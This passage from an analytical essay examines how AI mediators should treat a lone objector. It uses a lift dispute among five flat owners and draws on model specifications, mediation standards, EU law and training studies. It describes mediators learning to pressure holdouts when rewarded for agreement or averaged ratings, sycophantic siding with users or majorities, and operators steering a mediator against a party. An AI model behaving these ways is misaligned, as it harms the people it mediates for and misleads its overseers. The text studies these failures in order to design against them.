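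Threats and coercion are good reasons to stop any mediation, because an agreement signed out of fear isn't voluntary. A participant's inability to communicate is a reason to adjust the process or pause it. An objector's denial of responsibility shouldn't count against her, since she has no offence to admit. A mediator that excluded people for denying they were part of the problem could exclude almost anyone who disagreed.

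"Threat" also needs a narrow definition. The ground-floor owner is threatening her neighbour if she says something might happen to his car, but if she says she will go to court, she is describing what she will do if they don't reach an agreement. Software that looks for hostile language could easily confuse the two.

### Disruptive manner and inconvenient interests

Under the IETF's current moderation policy, nobody is disruptive "solely because they are outside the rough consensus" (Eggert and Lear, *IETF Community Moderation*, 2026). A mediator needs the same rule because the people with the most to lose have the most reason to get angry, interrupt and repeat themselves. A limit on angry messages would silence objectors more often than supporters, even if it never mentioned anyone's views. The majority also benefits from an objector's absence, so it has a motive to find her behaviour intolerable.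 *Reason Against the Machine* (2021), a review of research on online deliberation, warns that excessive moderation can exclude under-represented groups or lead people to censor themselves.

A participant's manner can also be misleading. A facilitator interviewed by Shapland and colleagues remembered a shoplifter who laughed when nervous and asked the facilitator to warn the victim beforehand. Without the warning, the victim might have taken the laughter for mockery. When this facilitator's team expected difficult behaviour, they discussed it openly with the person and agreed in advance what would happen.

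A mediator can check its judgement by asking whether it would treat a supporter of the lift the same way. If the ground-floor owner posts the same complaint ten times, the mediator should find out whether anybody has answered it. If nobody has, it should ask the other owners to respond. If they have and she carries on, a limit on repeated messages is fair, as long as it also applies to the fourth-floor owner when he repeatedly posts about his knees.

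*A Short Guide to Consensus Building* recommends dealing with disruption in stages. The mediator first reminds the person of the ground rules they signed, then asks the participants closest to them to step in. If that fails, the meeting adjourns so the group can persuade the person to behave or leave. As a last resort, the group asks the authorities to remove them. Starting gently makes sense, but in the third stage the ground-floor owner would face four neighbours who would all benefit if she left.

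The IETF separates these roles better, because its moderators can't belong to the bodies that hear appeals against their decisions. Moderators are expected to take the least action necessary, and must immediately tell anyone whose participation they restrict. Someone suspended indefinitely can ask to return after a year.

Removing a person also shouldn't remove their interests from the discussion. If the ground-floor owner were removed for threatening somebody, the lift would still cost her 30, so she should be able to send a representative or comment in writing.

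### What an AI may do alone

An AI mediator can safely act on its own when a step is easy to reverse and applies to everyone. It needs the group's prior consent for steps that restrict one person or commit the group, and it needs a human to handle steps that exclude someone or require a contested judgement about them.

| Who decides | Steps |
|---|---|
| The AI alone | Run a speaking queue, prompt quiet people, record dissent, suggest a break, pause and call a human after a threat |
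| The AI, under rules the group accepted beforehand | Call the final vote, limit one person's messages, choose a drafting group, hold a session without someone |
| A human with no stake | Rule that the group has answered an objection, judge whether someone is able to take part, remove someone, end the mediation |

The first row has the most evidence behind it. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a Stanford platform with automated moderation for groups of ideally 8 to 15 people. More than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025. Its designers limited how it can intervene, to keep it neutral, but it does privately encourage quiet people to speak. In a Finnish trial that the paper cites, researchers randomly assigned people to this platform, a video chat with a human moderator or an in-person meeting, and opinions shifted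 by similar amounts in all three. But participants on the platform exchange views without having to agree, so we can learn little from the trial about how software would treat someone the group wanted to override.

Under rough consensus, ruling that the group has answered an objection means deciding to go ahead. IETF chairs make this ruling using their own technical judgement, and participants can appeal it. An AI mediator that had also written the draft would be judging objections to its own work.

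Ending the mediation isn't neutral either, because it leaves everyone with their walk-away option, which for the ground-floor owner may be a vote she is sure to lose. The AI should be able to pause the mediation when something goes wrong, but a human should decide whether to end it. That human shouldn't be the fourth-floor owner, even if he is the convenor.

### People who can't leave

Voluntary groups can rely on members being free to leave. Seeds for Change suggests that a group which keeps dividing over the same issues might split in two, and that a member who doesn't share its aims might be better off leaving. But an employee who leaves loses her wages, and a tenant who leaves loses her home. The Model Standards allow any party to withdraw from a mediation, but an employee or tenant who withdraws is still subject to what the others decide.

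Suppose an employer uses an AI mediator to help a team of ten choose their working hours. Nine want to start at 6 a.m., but the tenth has to take her child to school. Nine out of ten meets the 90% threshold. She can't stand aside from her own shifts, and she may be afraid to have her dissent recorded if her manager will read it. The mediator should let her object in private and tell her where to get independent advice, such as from a union. If she appeals, someone other than the manager who set up the mediation should hear the appeal.

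Some things shouldn't depend on a vote, such as whether to put a camera in one housemate's bedroom. She could agree to the camera herself, but there are other rights that nobody can give up. In the United States, for example, employees covered by the federal minimum wage can't waive it, so a team's unanimous agreement to work for less would have no legal force.

A mediator that checks only how many people support a proposal would treat that agreement as a complete success. If a proposal might affect a right of this kind, an AI mediator should tell everyone that it might and ask a qualified human to check the law before the group discusses it further, even if nobody has objected.

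## Writing the rules for an AI mediator

An AI mediator will pause after a threat or ask a lawyer about someone's rights only if someone has instructed it to. Whoever writes the instructions can omit these safeguards, and can also favour one side without naming anyone.

### Whom the mediator serves

Suppose the building's manager sets up the mediator, and he earns a fee if the lift goes ahead. He tells it to "help the owners agree on the new lift by the end of the month". This instruction makes a lift the only successful outcome, though it sounds harmless. It gives the mediator a reason to keep trying to persuade the ground-floor owner, and no reason to ask the fourth-floor owner whether a stairlift would do. The deadline puts more pressure on the ground-floor owner, because she hasn't agreed yet.

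Changing whom the mediator serves only partly fixes this.

| Whom it serves | Instruction | What her refusal becomes |
|---|---|---|
| The manager | Get an agreement on the lift this month | An obstacle |
| The group | Find the plan with the largest total gain | A loss of 30 to set against a gain of 50 |
| Each owner | Get this owner the best possible deal | A reason to ask for 29, while helping the others pay only 10 |

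No single mediator can follow the last instruction, because the five owners are bargaining over the same money. Each owner could have a separate AI adviser to do that.

The mediator would do better to run a process that all five owners have accepted. It should tell each owner the truth, keep their confidences and record their objections accurately, and neither the manager nor the majority should be able to cancel these duties. The manager can still choose practical settings, such as the language and the meeting times.

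### Anthropic's constitution

AI developers publish rules for their general-purpose models, and a mediator built on such a model inherits them. Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes people whose instructions Claude should weigh from people whose interests it should merely consider. The first group, called principals, consists of Anthropic, "operators" (usually businesses that build products on Claude) and "users" (the people who talk to it). Everyone else is a non-principal. If Claude negotiates for someone, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other party but shouldn't represent that party's interests.

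In the lift dispute, the manager is the operator, and any owner who writes to the mediator is a user. But if the manager collects the owners' emails and pastes them in, the ground-floor owner becomes a non-principal. Claude should still care about her wellbeing, but she loses several protections the constitution reserves for users. An objector is better protected if she can write to the mediator directly.

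When an operator and a user want different things, Claude should usually follow the operator. It should even follow an unexplained instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it. Askell and colleagues give the example of an airline that tells Claude not to discuss the weather, probably because customers might take its answer as a forecast of delays. But an operator may not use Claude to work against users' basic interests. Claude shouldn't invent urgency, exploit users' emotions or withhold information in a way that harms them.

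The manager could exploit the gap between these two principles. Suppose he writes "Do not discuss the deeds", and the deeds may contain the clause that gives each owner a veto. The mediator can't tell whether he wants to stop software from giving legal advice or to hide the veto. The constitution provides a partial safeguard, because Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with so that they can ask elsewhere. But the ground-floor owner would learn that she needs a lawyer only if she thought to ask about the deeds.

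Most of this guidance on conflict concerns an operator and a user, whereas the lift dispute is between users. Operators can give users extra permissions, up to the level of their own. In an office, it may make sense to give a project leader more control than a trainee. But if the manager gave the fourth-floor owner more control over the mediation, one side would be running it. Claude should also respect a user's right to decide matters "within their own life and purview", but the lift is within the purview of all five owners.

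To be even-handed, Claude should by default keep its opinions on contested political topics to itself, though it may discuss the arguments. A mediator needs to be reticent about much more than politics. For example, it shouldn't volunteer an opinion on whether the ground-floor owner should accept 12.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) gives OpenAI's own rules the most authority, followed by the developer's instructions and then the user's. If two instructions of equal rank conflict, the later one replaces the earlier one.

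That makes sense when one person changes their mind. But in a group chat, all five owners would be users of equal rank. If the ground-floor owner asks the mediator to keep her objection in the summary and the fourth-floor owner then asks it to remove the objection, his request takes precedence because it came later. A capable model would probably detect that two people were disagreeing, but it would need another principle to decide between them.

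OpenAI gives developers a lot of freedom, reasoning that a developer who restricts users too much will lose them to competitors. In this case, the manager is the customer, and the ground-floor owner can't switch to another mediator on her own.

The protection against steering is also uneven. OpenAI rules out using its models for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy, whoever deploys them. But objectivity is only a default, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that an explicit instruction can override it. OpenAI promises never to use its own system messages to compromise objectivity in products like ChatGPT, and it encourages outside developers to follow the same principle but doesn't require it. So the manager could perhaps tell a mediator built on an OpenAI model to argue for the lift, as long as it didn't manipulate anyone and he followed OpenAI's usage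 policies.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The new edition updates the ranking of instructions and has five core values, including "human agency" and "care". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to everyone affected and following relevant professional norms, which for a mediator would presumably include impartiality. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the two editions and finds them similar in philosophy and in practice.

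These values suit mediation better than a ranking does, but they don't settle whose agency counts. A lift would let the fourth-floor owner go out more often, but it would deprive the ground-floor owner of a choice about her own home.

A more useful idea for groups, dating from September 2025, is that an AI agent should act only within a scope agreed with the user, like a consultant working under a contract (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*). A mediator should agree its scope with all five owners, and the manager shouldn't be able to change it alone.

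### Professional and legal rules

Mediators' organisations have started to write rules for AI, mostly assuming that the mediator is human. The International Bar Association's *Guidelines on the use of generative AI in mediation* (2025) suggest how mediators, parties, their representatives and mediation institutions could use AI, then set out the risks and ways to manage them. They end with a sample statement that people can use to tell the others involved that they have used AI or will use it.

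The guidelines cover systems that generate content but not those that follow fixed rules. They would cover the language model that drafts statements in the Habermas Machine, but the Schulze count that picks the winning statement seems to fall outside them if taken by itself. The count may matter more to an objector than the drafting does, so a mediator should disclose both.

The Association of Family and Conciliation Courts (AFCC) sets firmer duties in its *Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2025), though these, like the 2005 Model Standards, aren't binding on their own. A mediator may depart from a "should" only with a very strong reason and must always follow a "shall". Most of the duties about technology, which explicitly includes AI, use "should". The mediator should explain a tool's benefits, difficulties and alternatives, get informed consent from every party, and regularly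 evaluate the tool. The rule against pressing people to settle uses "shall".

Before asking anyone to consent to mediation, the mediator must question each party separately and confidentially about past or present domestic abuse, and must keep watching for signs of it afterwards. In a family dispute, an objector who suddenly agrees to everything may be afraid. An AI can ask these questions in a private chat, but it can't tell whether the other party has the password of the person answering or is sitting beside them. A trained human should do this screening, preferably somewhere the other party can't listen.

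AFCC is equally strict about conflicts of interest. A mediator whose impartiality is compromised must withdraw, even if every party wants to continue. By that standard, an AI instructed to deliver a lift shouldn't mediate, even if all five owners sign a waiver.

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but it covers only some AI mediators. Its list of "high-risk" systems includes those intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, or "to be used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution". A recital, which guides interpretation, limits this to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties. The Act also exempts some listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks.

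So whether an AI mediator is high-risk depends on what it does, not on what it's called. An AI that interprets the deeds for a dispute resolution body and proposes a settlement on that basis is probably high-risk, while one that manages speaking turns or redrafts a plan to preserve daylight probably isn't. For systems on this list, a 2026 amendment postponed high-risk duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight until 2 December 2027.

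This distinction has an odd result for objectors. An AI may face strict duties if it gives the ground-floor owner a cautious reading of the clause, but few if it spends an hour talking her out of her objection without mentioning the law. The Act bans deceptive and manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, but ordinary pressure to settle would rarely meet that standard.

### A rule for responding to an objector

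The rule proposed here covers when a mediator should challenge an objector, accommodate her or let the group go ahead, which none of these documents does. It is untested, but it is specific enough for someone to check whether a mediator followed it.

Before the mediation starts, the mediator tells everyone that it is an AI. It also tells them who set it up, who pays for it, who can read private messages and how the group will make its decision. It shows them every instruction that concerns the outcome, and tells them if anyone changes one.

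When someone objects, the mediator first establishes:

- what each participant would gain or lose under the proposal, compared with today
- what each would get without an agreement, and which existing rule determines that
- the objector's reasons, in words she has approved
- which of her reasons, and which of the majority's, depend on facts that someone could check
- whether anyone is afraid, can't follow the discussion or might lose a legal right

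It then takes these steps in order.

1. **Refer.** If anyone is afraid, can't follow the discussion or might lose a legal right, the mediator pauses and calls a human who has no stake in the outcome.
2. **Challenge.** If a reason on either side depends on a doubtful fact, the mediator shows both sides the evidence and asks about it. It stops once the person understands the offer or doesn't want to discuss it further, and returns to the point only if something new comes up.
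3. **Accommodate.** If the objector would still lose something, the mediator looks for packages that leave nobody worse off than today, and shows the group several. If there are none, it says so.
4. **Go ahead.** The mediator helps the group proceed without her agreement only if a rule older than the proposal lets the group bind her, each of her objections has a written reply, and the group will cover her loss in full even though she refuses to sign. If they dispute the size of the loss, an independent person estimates it. If she objects on principle and loses nothing else, the group owes her a reply but no payment. A human with no stake confirms that all this has happened.
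5. **Step back.** In any other case, the mediator records that the participants did not agree, and why. They can still use whatever powers they have, but the mediator doesn't run the vote, draft the terms or call the result a consensus.

Step 3 requires adding up the participants' gains and losses. If participants can pay one another and the total is zero or more, some package leaves nobody worse off, because payments between them don't change the total. For the lift the total is 20, so such a package exists.

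### The rule applied to the lift

Suppose a majority can bind the ground-floor owner, and a survey confirms that she would lose 10 in light and quiet. She has her facts right, so the mediator has nothing to challenge. It shows the owners several packages, including the one in which she pays nothing and receives 12 while the others share the cost in proportion to their benefit. Its next step depends on their answers.

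| What the owners do | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| All five accept the package | Records an agreement |
| She refuses 12 and asks for 29 | Helps the others go ahead, after an independent estimate of her loss and a human check, if they still excuse her from paying and give her the 12 |
| The other four refuse to pay her anything and want to vote on the original plan | Steps back, and records that the owners turned down a package in which nobody lost |

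If she has a veto, step 4 is never available, and the mediator can only help the owners look for terms she will sign.

In the last row of the table she still ends up 30 worse off. The rule doesn't prevent this, because an AI that could block a lawful vote would no longer be a mediator. The rule does deny the majority the mediator's help and the right to say that everyone agreed. Some majorities won't care, but others may prefer to pay 12 rather than explain that record to the neighbour they outvoted.

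### A case where the rule gives an uncomfortable answer

Ten flats share ten parking spaces that nobody allocated. One owner has used two of them for eight years. A nurse who has just moved in has none, so she parks on another street and walks home after her night shifts. Everyone except that owner wants one space per flat. His second space is worth 6 to him and would be worth 8 to the nurse.

He would be 6 worse off than he is today, so the mediator looks for a package that covers his loss. The other eight owners gain nothing from the change, so any contribution would leave them worse off, and only the nurse can pay. The mediator drafts an offer in which she pays between 6 and 8, although every other owner got the same thing for free.

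This happens because the rule measures losses from the present arrangement, however that arrangement came about. An exception for undeserved advantages would prevent this, but the mediator would then have to decide who deserves what. The upper owners could argue that the ground-floor owner never earned her quiet either, and a convenor could write the exception in his own favor.

It seems better to keep the rule and make its starting point clear. The mediator should show the owners a second calculation that starts from one space each, in which the man loses nothing that was his and the nurse owes him nothing. If the owners have the power to allocate spaces by majority vote, they can give her one without paying him, though the mediator won't help them do it. The nurse would then get her space, but only after the mediator had suggested that she buy it. Groups that find this unacceptable could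 agree on a different starting point before anyone has a space to lose.

### Fixed rules or judgement

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about how much of this to write down. Anthropic replaced an earlier list of standalone principles with explanations, because it wants Claude to apply the reasons behind a rule in situations nobody foresaw. Askell and colleagues also worry about what a model learns from a narrow rule. If they taught Claude always to recommend professional help when people discussed their emotions, it might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. A mediator told to refer every difficult case to a human might similarly learn to get rid of difficult people.

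OpenAI argues that greater intelligence doesn't determine which trade-offs a model should make between values, and that people can debate a rule only if they can read it. This is a strong argument in mediation. If the mediator leaves out the ground-floor owner's objection, she can point to the written rule it broke. If it were only required to use good judgement, she would have to argue that its judgement was bad, against a system that writes faster than she does.

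The companies differ only in degree. Anthropic keeps some absolute prohibitions, and OpenAI uses lists of considerations for grey areas and now puts more weight on judgement. Askell and colleagues accept that fixed rules make sense when mistakes are severe, judgement may be unreliable, or flexibility would give people a reason to manipulate the model. The last condition fits mediation closely. If the fourth-floor owner knows that a good enough argument will persuade the mediator to skip a step, he will work on that argument instead of an offer.

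Fixed rules should therefore govern the disclosures, the referrals to a human and the conditions for going ahead. It is better to let the mediator use its judgement when working out why someone objects, choosing which packages to show and deciding how to word a question, because it could easily follow a fixed rule on these without achieving the rule's purpose. For example, a mediator required to offer three packages could offer three nearly identical ones, such as 12.0, 12.1 and 12.2.

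Well-chosen worked examples can guide judgement. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in a difficult case. A rulebook for mediators should include the parking spaces example, along with the reasons for the answer and the objections to it.

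## Training a mediator to follow the rules

A developer can put such rules in a model's instructions, but the model may not follow them if earlier training has given it other habits. Further training can change those habits. The developer scores the model's attempts and adjusts the model to do more of whatever scored well. If the score, which researchers call a training signal, leaves out what the objector loses, the mediator can learn to score well in ways that harm her.

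### What to reward

The simplest training signal is agreement. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), a simulated mediation succeeds only if every party accepts. An objector's refusal therefore counts as a failure, but a mediator that wears the ground-floor owner down until she accepts the original plan, at a loss of 30, scores as well as one that finds her a package worth 2. Wearing down one person may also take less work than persuading four to pay more.

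*ProMediConv* (2026) describes a mediator that gets feedback during the conversation. Language models play the parties in conversations of up to 20 turns, and another model repeatedly judges the mediation's progress. The system averages several of these judgements, which reduces random error but not a bias they all share. If the judge scores an objection as a lack of progress, the mediator may learn to avoid asking about objections.

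Participants' ratings are another possible signal. Suppose the owners rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5 under two outcomes.

| | A package that covers her loss | The original plan, after the mediator wears her down |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four upper owners | 4 | 5 |
| Ground-floor owner | 4 | 1 |
| Average | 4.0 | 4.2 |

The average rating rises even though hers falls from 4 to 1, so training on the average would teach the mediator to pressure her. The developer should look at each person's rating separately.

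Even separate ratings can reward the wrong behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. Participants whose AI took their side rated its answers about 9% higher than other participants rated a less agreeable AI's. They were also surer that they had been right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. A mediator could therefore earn high ratings by privately telling each owner that they were right, and leave the five further apart.

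Experts can catch pressure that a participant didn't notice, such as a summary that softens her complaint. They are too expensive to judge every message, so developers often use a model as the judge, and its judgments need to be checked against people's. Simulated disputes are also cheap, and they let a developer try many approaches on the same case. But if a simulated objector gives in more easily than a real one would, the mediator learns to pressure objectors.

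### How GUIDE learned its rules

*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) describes GUIDE, the most detailed attempt so far to train a facilitator on real group conversations. The researchers recruited 432 people in groups of three. Each group discussed a policy, negotiated over up to $10 and chose a charity, which produced 432 conversations. An AI facilitator took part in each conversation, following instructions the researchers had written for that task. The researchers then had language models write a single set of rules, or playbook, for all three tasks. The playbook started empty, and each round of learning went as follows.

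1. A model reads ten recorded conversations, with their outcomes and the participants' ratings and comments, and draws lessons from them.
2. A model uses the lessons to add, edit, merge or delete rules.
3. The facilitator responds to moments from other recorded conversations, once with the new playbook and once with the previous one. It decides whether to speak, and lists the rules behind its decision.
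4. A judge model compares the two responses without knowing which playbook produced which.
5. A model labels each rule the facilitator cited as helpful, harmful or neutral. The system deletes rules that do more harm than good, and rules that go unused for five rounds.
6. A model looks for mistakes that the new playbook made more than once, and passes on lessons for the next round.

After 30 rounds the playbook had 53 rules. The underlying model never changed.

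Labelling each rule separately matters for objectors. If every rule cited in a bad response were labelled as at fault, rules for tense moments would accumulate bad labels because those moments are difficult, and the system might delete the ones that protect a lone dissenter. In one comparison, labelling every cited rule this way would have faulted 27 of 38 citations, while labelling them separately faulted only 5.

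The judge also had to be revised, because its first version agreed poorly with human annotators and led the playbook to require a message every few turns, which none of them had endorsed. Liu and colleagues rewrote its instructions until it matched the annotators' majority view on 80% of 50 test moments. Individual annotators agreed with one another only 47% of the time, so many of them disagreed with the majority view. Each moment had four votes, and three annotators could outvote the only one who noticed that a participant was giving in under pressure.

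### What GUIDE achieved

Liu and colleagues tested the playbook on 736 moments from conversations that weren't used to develop it. The judge preferred its choices to those of the task-specific facilitators 61.4% of the time, counting ties as half. Because the same judge had guided the playbook's development, this result partly measures how well the playbook fit that judge's preferences. Nearly half of its wins came from rules about staying quiet or waiting. A mediator's silence can give an objector time to explain herself, but it can also leave her alone with four people pressing her.

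The live study is better evidence. Another 462 people, again in threes, held 462 conversations with the new facilitator.

| | Task-specific instructions | Learned playbook |
|---|---|---|
| Friction and anger, out of 5 | 1.60 | 1.42 |
| Comfort speaking up, out of 5 | 4.63 | 4.69 |
| Groups that agreed on a charity | 88.2% | 83.8% |
| Groups that agreed on who would share the money | 90.3% | 89.6% |

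The differences in agreement could easily be chance. The facilitator also spoke about 25% less often. Members of the same group gave more similar ratings for friction, safety, comfort and feeling heard, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign of fairness. The spread of friction ratings may have narrowed partly because the average moved closer to 1, the lowest possible score, which left less room for ratings to differ. The spread is also averaged over many groups, so some groups could still contain one miserable person.

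Liu and colleagues tested the learned playbook later, on new people who were less enthusiastic about AI facilitators from the start, instead of randomly assigning groups to the two facilitators. The calmer conversations might therefore reflect who took part. Participants also rated the new facilitator as less productive, and their initial scepticism explains only part of the lower rating.

The measures of success capture little about objectors. In the negotiation, players A and B could share $9 if they left out C, while all three could share only $10. A and B therefore did better by excluding C, who got nothing, and the study counted such a deal as an agreement. Before negotiating, each player privately stated a walk-away point, but the facilitator never saw it.

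### What the 53 rules would do to an objector

Several of GUIDE's rules deal with quiet members, stalled talks or a single person who disagrees.

| Situation | What the facilitator should do |
|---|---|
| Someone is quiet | Ask them about a specific point or a detail of the proposal |
| Someone speaks for another member | Step in at once, so that nobody mistakes this for consent |
| Someone gives way early, or says the majority wins | Ask them to explain their original view |
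| Someone flatly rejects a proposal | Let the others try to persuade them before calling it a deadlock |
| One person's demands cause a deadlock | Restate what will happen if there is no agreement |
| Everyone agrees quickly and enthusiastically | Don't look for hidden disagreement |

The ground-floor owner would benefit from the rules on quiet members, consent and early concessions, but the rules for stalled talks would be harder on her. Her four neighbours would get time to pressure her, and then the facilitator would remind everyone what happens without a deal, which is a threat only to her if a majority can bind her.

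None of the 53 rules tells the facilitator to look for a change that would reduce an objector's loss. One rule forbids numerical examples and hypothetical breakdowns, because they might anchor the group's decision. That worry is reasonable, but the rule would stop a mediator from showing the owners several ways to split the cost of the lift.

A mediator using the playbook also tends to accept quick agreement, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The instructions for drawing lessons may be part of the reason. They recommend that when someone says "I'm good with whatever", the mediator validate the compromise and move to "lock in the agreement". The judge's instructions treat such a concession as shallow if it is made with most of the time left and no reasons given. The instructions for drawing lessons also list each group's ratings as averages, so one person's low score could go unnoticed unless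 they explained it in a comment.

In one of the recorded negotiations, player A, who had the strongest bargaining position, offered within two minutes to take $2 so that the others could have $4 each. The facilitator asked the other two whether they agreed, and they did. A may have been generous or may have wanted to avoid an argument. The transcript doesn't show which, so a model trained on it could learn to treat giving in as generosity.

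### Models that side with whoever is talking

A language model is also biased in a dispute, because it tends to agree with the person it is talking to. Researchers call this sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an online forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the writer they weren't at fault in 51% of cases. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships. Claude had often agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only one side.

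A stricter test is to tell a model about the same conflict from each side. Klem and Peters did this with 1,000 conflicts in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), and counted how often a model told both people that they weren't at fault. DeepSeek told both people this 43% of the time in its consumer chat service, but 82.3% of the time through the interface developers use to build products. A mediator built on a model may therefore behave quite differently from the chatbot of the same name.

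Giving a model both sides of a dispute doesn't remove its bias towards the user. For *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) wrote 60 disputes with a full account from each party and asked two older models whom they sided with. Both models tended to favour whichever account was labelled "my side". When Christian and Mazor told one of them, GPT-4.1, not to be sycophantic, it favoured the other party instead. The researchers got better results by showing the model the answer of a copy that had seen only neutral labels, such as "Person D" and "Person Q". Even then, the models were more likely to accept the copy's answer when it favoured the user.

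A mediator that talks to the ground-floor owner and each of her neighbours in private might therefore encourage each of them too much. In a group chat, it talks to all five together, but four of them want the lift. According to *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), more capable models resist a majority but yield to a unanimous group. The mediator may therefore be most likely to give way when the ground-floor owner most needs it not to, after she has stopped writing and the other four insist that they have dealt with her objection.

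A mediator can also make the opposite mistake. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes models that hedge on correct claims to avoid seeming dismissive of people outside the conversation. If a survey has settled that the motor is silent, the mediator shouldn't call the noise "disputed" out of politeness to an absent owner.

### A playbook, fine-tuning or principles

A readable playbook like GUIDE's is a big advantage for objectors. The ground-floor owner could read the rule about deadlocks, ask why it applies only to her, and have it changed before the mediation starts. The facilitator cites rules for every decision, so she could also check which ones it claimed to follow. But having a rule doesn't ensure that the model uses it. GUIDE's playbook included a rule to check agreements for errors, but the facilitator rarely did. The share of agreed splits that fell short of the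 total rose from 2.3% to 8.7%, though the increase could be due to chance. Christian and Mazor's results also suggest that a written instruction may not remove a model's tendency to take sides.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. In *ProMediConv*, for example, a small model trained by reward plans the mediator's next move. Fine-tuning can change habits that instructions don't, but nobody can read the result as a list of rules, so a habit of pressing the last holdout to agree might go unnoticed until the model has mediated many disputes. Fine-tuning for one quality can also damage another. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that warmer models were also more sycophantic, so training a mediator to sound kind risks making it sycophantic too.

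Developers can also train a model by grading its responses against written principles. To reduce sycophancy about relationships, Anthropic created scenarios in which people pushed back or gave a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two responses to each scenario, and another copy of Claude graded how well they followed Claude's constitution. The next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor in a test that continued conversations where earlier models had gone wrong. Anthropic doesn't claim that this training caused the improvement, since much else changed between the models. People can read the principles but can't see exactly what the model learned from them. If the grader has the same blind spots as the model, its grades won't correct them.

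Developers may also need to address sycophancy before the reward stage. In Yang, Zehr and colleagues' *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), three small open models were already sycophantic after learning from example answers, before any training on which answers people prefer. If larger models are similar, developers should check that the example conversations don't flatter the speaker.

These methods work best together. Training on principles and examples can weaken the habit of taking sides. The playbook lists the conditions for going ahead without someone, so all five owners can read them. Ordinary software should enforce the conditions it can check, such as whether each objection has a written reply, because a model may skip a rule it has been given.

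### Training cases for fair and unfair objections

A mediator has to learn that only some objections deserve a better offer. If the objector has been wronged in every training case, the mediator will learn to side with whoever disagrees, much as GPT-4.1 overcorrected against the user. A better design would use pairs of cases that differ in only one detail, where that detail should change what the mediator does in some pairs but not others.

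| What differs between the two versions | What the mediator should do |
|---|---|
| A survey finds that the shaft would darken the ground-floor flat, or that it wouldn't | Look for a way to cover the loss, or show her the evidence |
| The third-floor owner refuses to sign because his share exceeds his benefit, or because he wants the best parking space | Look for a fairer split, or tell him that the parking space isn't a loss the others must cover |
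| The ground-floor owner accepts an offer that covers her loss, or accepts less after ten rounds of argument | Record the agreement, or stop and ask whether she really wants it |
| She describes her loss politely, or angrily | The same in both |
| The loss falls on her, or on the fourth-floor owner | The same in both |
| Her account carries the label "me", or "Person D" | The same in both |

The mediator should get credit only if it handles both versions correctly. Otherwise, a mediator that always looked for a better offer would be right in half of the survey cases without having learned to tell the two versions apart.

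Some cases should also run for many turns, because a mediator that starts out fair may become less fair later. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) found that models giving romantic advice became more likely to take the user's side as a conversation went on, although the shift was much smaller in one model than in another.

The labels for these cases should come from several sources, including invented disputes. The writer of an invented dispute decides whether the motor is noisy and how much each owner stands to lose, so nobody has to guess whether an objection rests on a real loss.

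For disputes between real people, researchers can ask about private values beforehand. As in Hale and Gratch's experiment, participants could divide points among the issues and earn bonuses based on those points, which gives them a reason to answer honestly. The points show what matters most to each person, but to tell whether a deal leaves someone worse off than no deal, researchers would also need that person's walk-away point, which Liu and colleagues collected. If someone said she would walk away below $3 and then accepted $2, her agreement deserves a closer look, though she may have changed her mind. These private answers should go to whoever scores the training, not to the mediator, which won't have them in a real dispute.

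Whether a question was too pushy is a matter of judgement, so experienced mediators and people who have been outvoted in a group should both label those cases. The two groups may notice different things, and where they disagree, the developer should keep both labels and the reasons for them instead of taking a majority vote. The ground-floor owner, or whoever plays her, should label summaries of her own words, because she is the best judge of whether they are accurate. A few weeks later, when the mediator is no longer there to persuade her, researchers could ask whether she still accepts the agreement.

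## Checking how a deployed mediator treats objectors

A mediator can do well in training and still treat objectors badly in use. The convenor may add instructions, real participants are less predictable than training cases, and the developer may replace the underlying model. Someone therefore has to check how the mediator treats objectors once it is deployed. An experiment with charities shows why it isn't enough to ask participants whether they were happy with the mediator, though that is the easiest check.

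### The charity experiments

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Aaron Parisi and colleagues at Google DeepMind had groups of three help decide how to divide $7,200 among nine charities. Their two experiments had 879 participants, about 3% of whom took part twice. Each group did three rounds, each with three new charities. In each round, members privately chose a split, discussed it in a five-minute text chat, and then privately chose again. Groups that ended closer to agreement had more influence over where the money went.

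One experiment, with 68 groups, compared three language models given the same short instruction to help the group agree on an exact split. The other, with 225 groups, used a single model and compared two styles of facilitation against having no facilitator. The AI mostly summarised in one style, while in the other it watched for problems, such as a silent member or a hasty agreement, and responded to them. Every group tried all three conditions in random order.

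| | No facilitator | Summarising AI | Problem-spotting AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in consensus score (0–100 scale) | 7.1 | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Share for the Global Fund for Women, compared with no facilitator | – | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |
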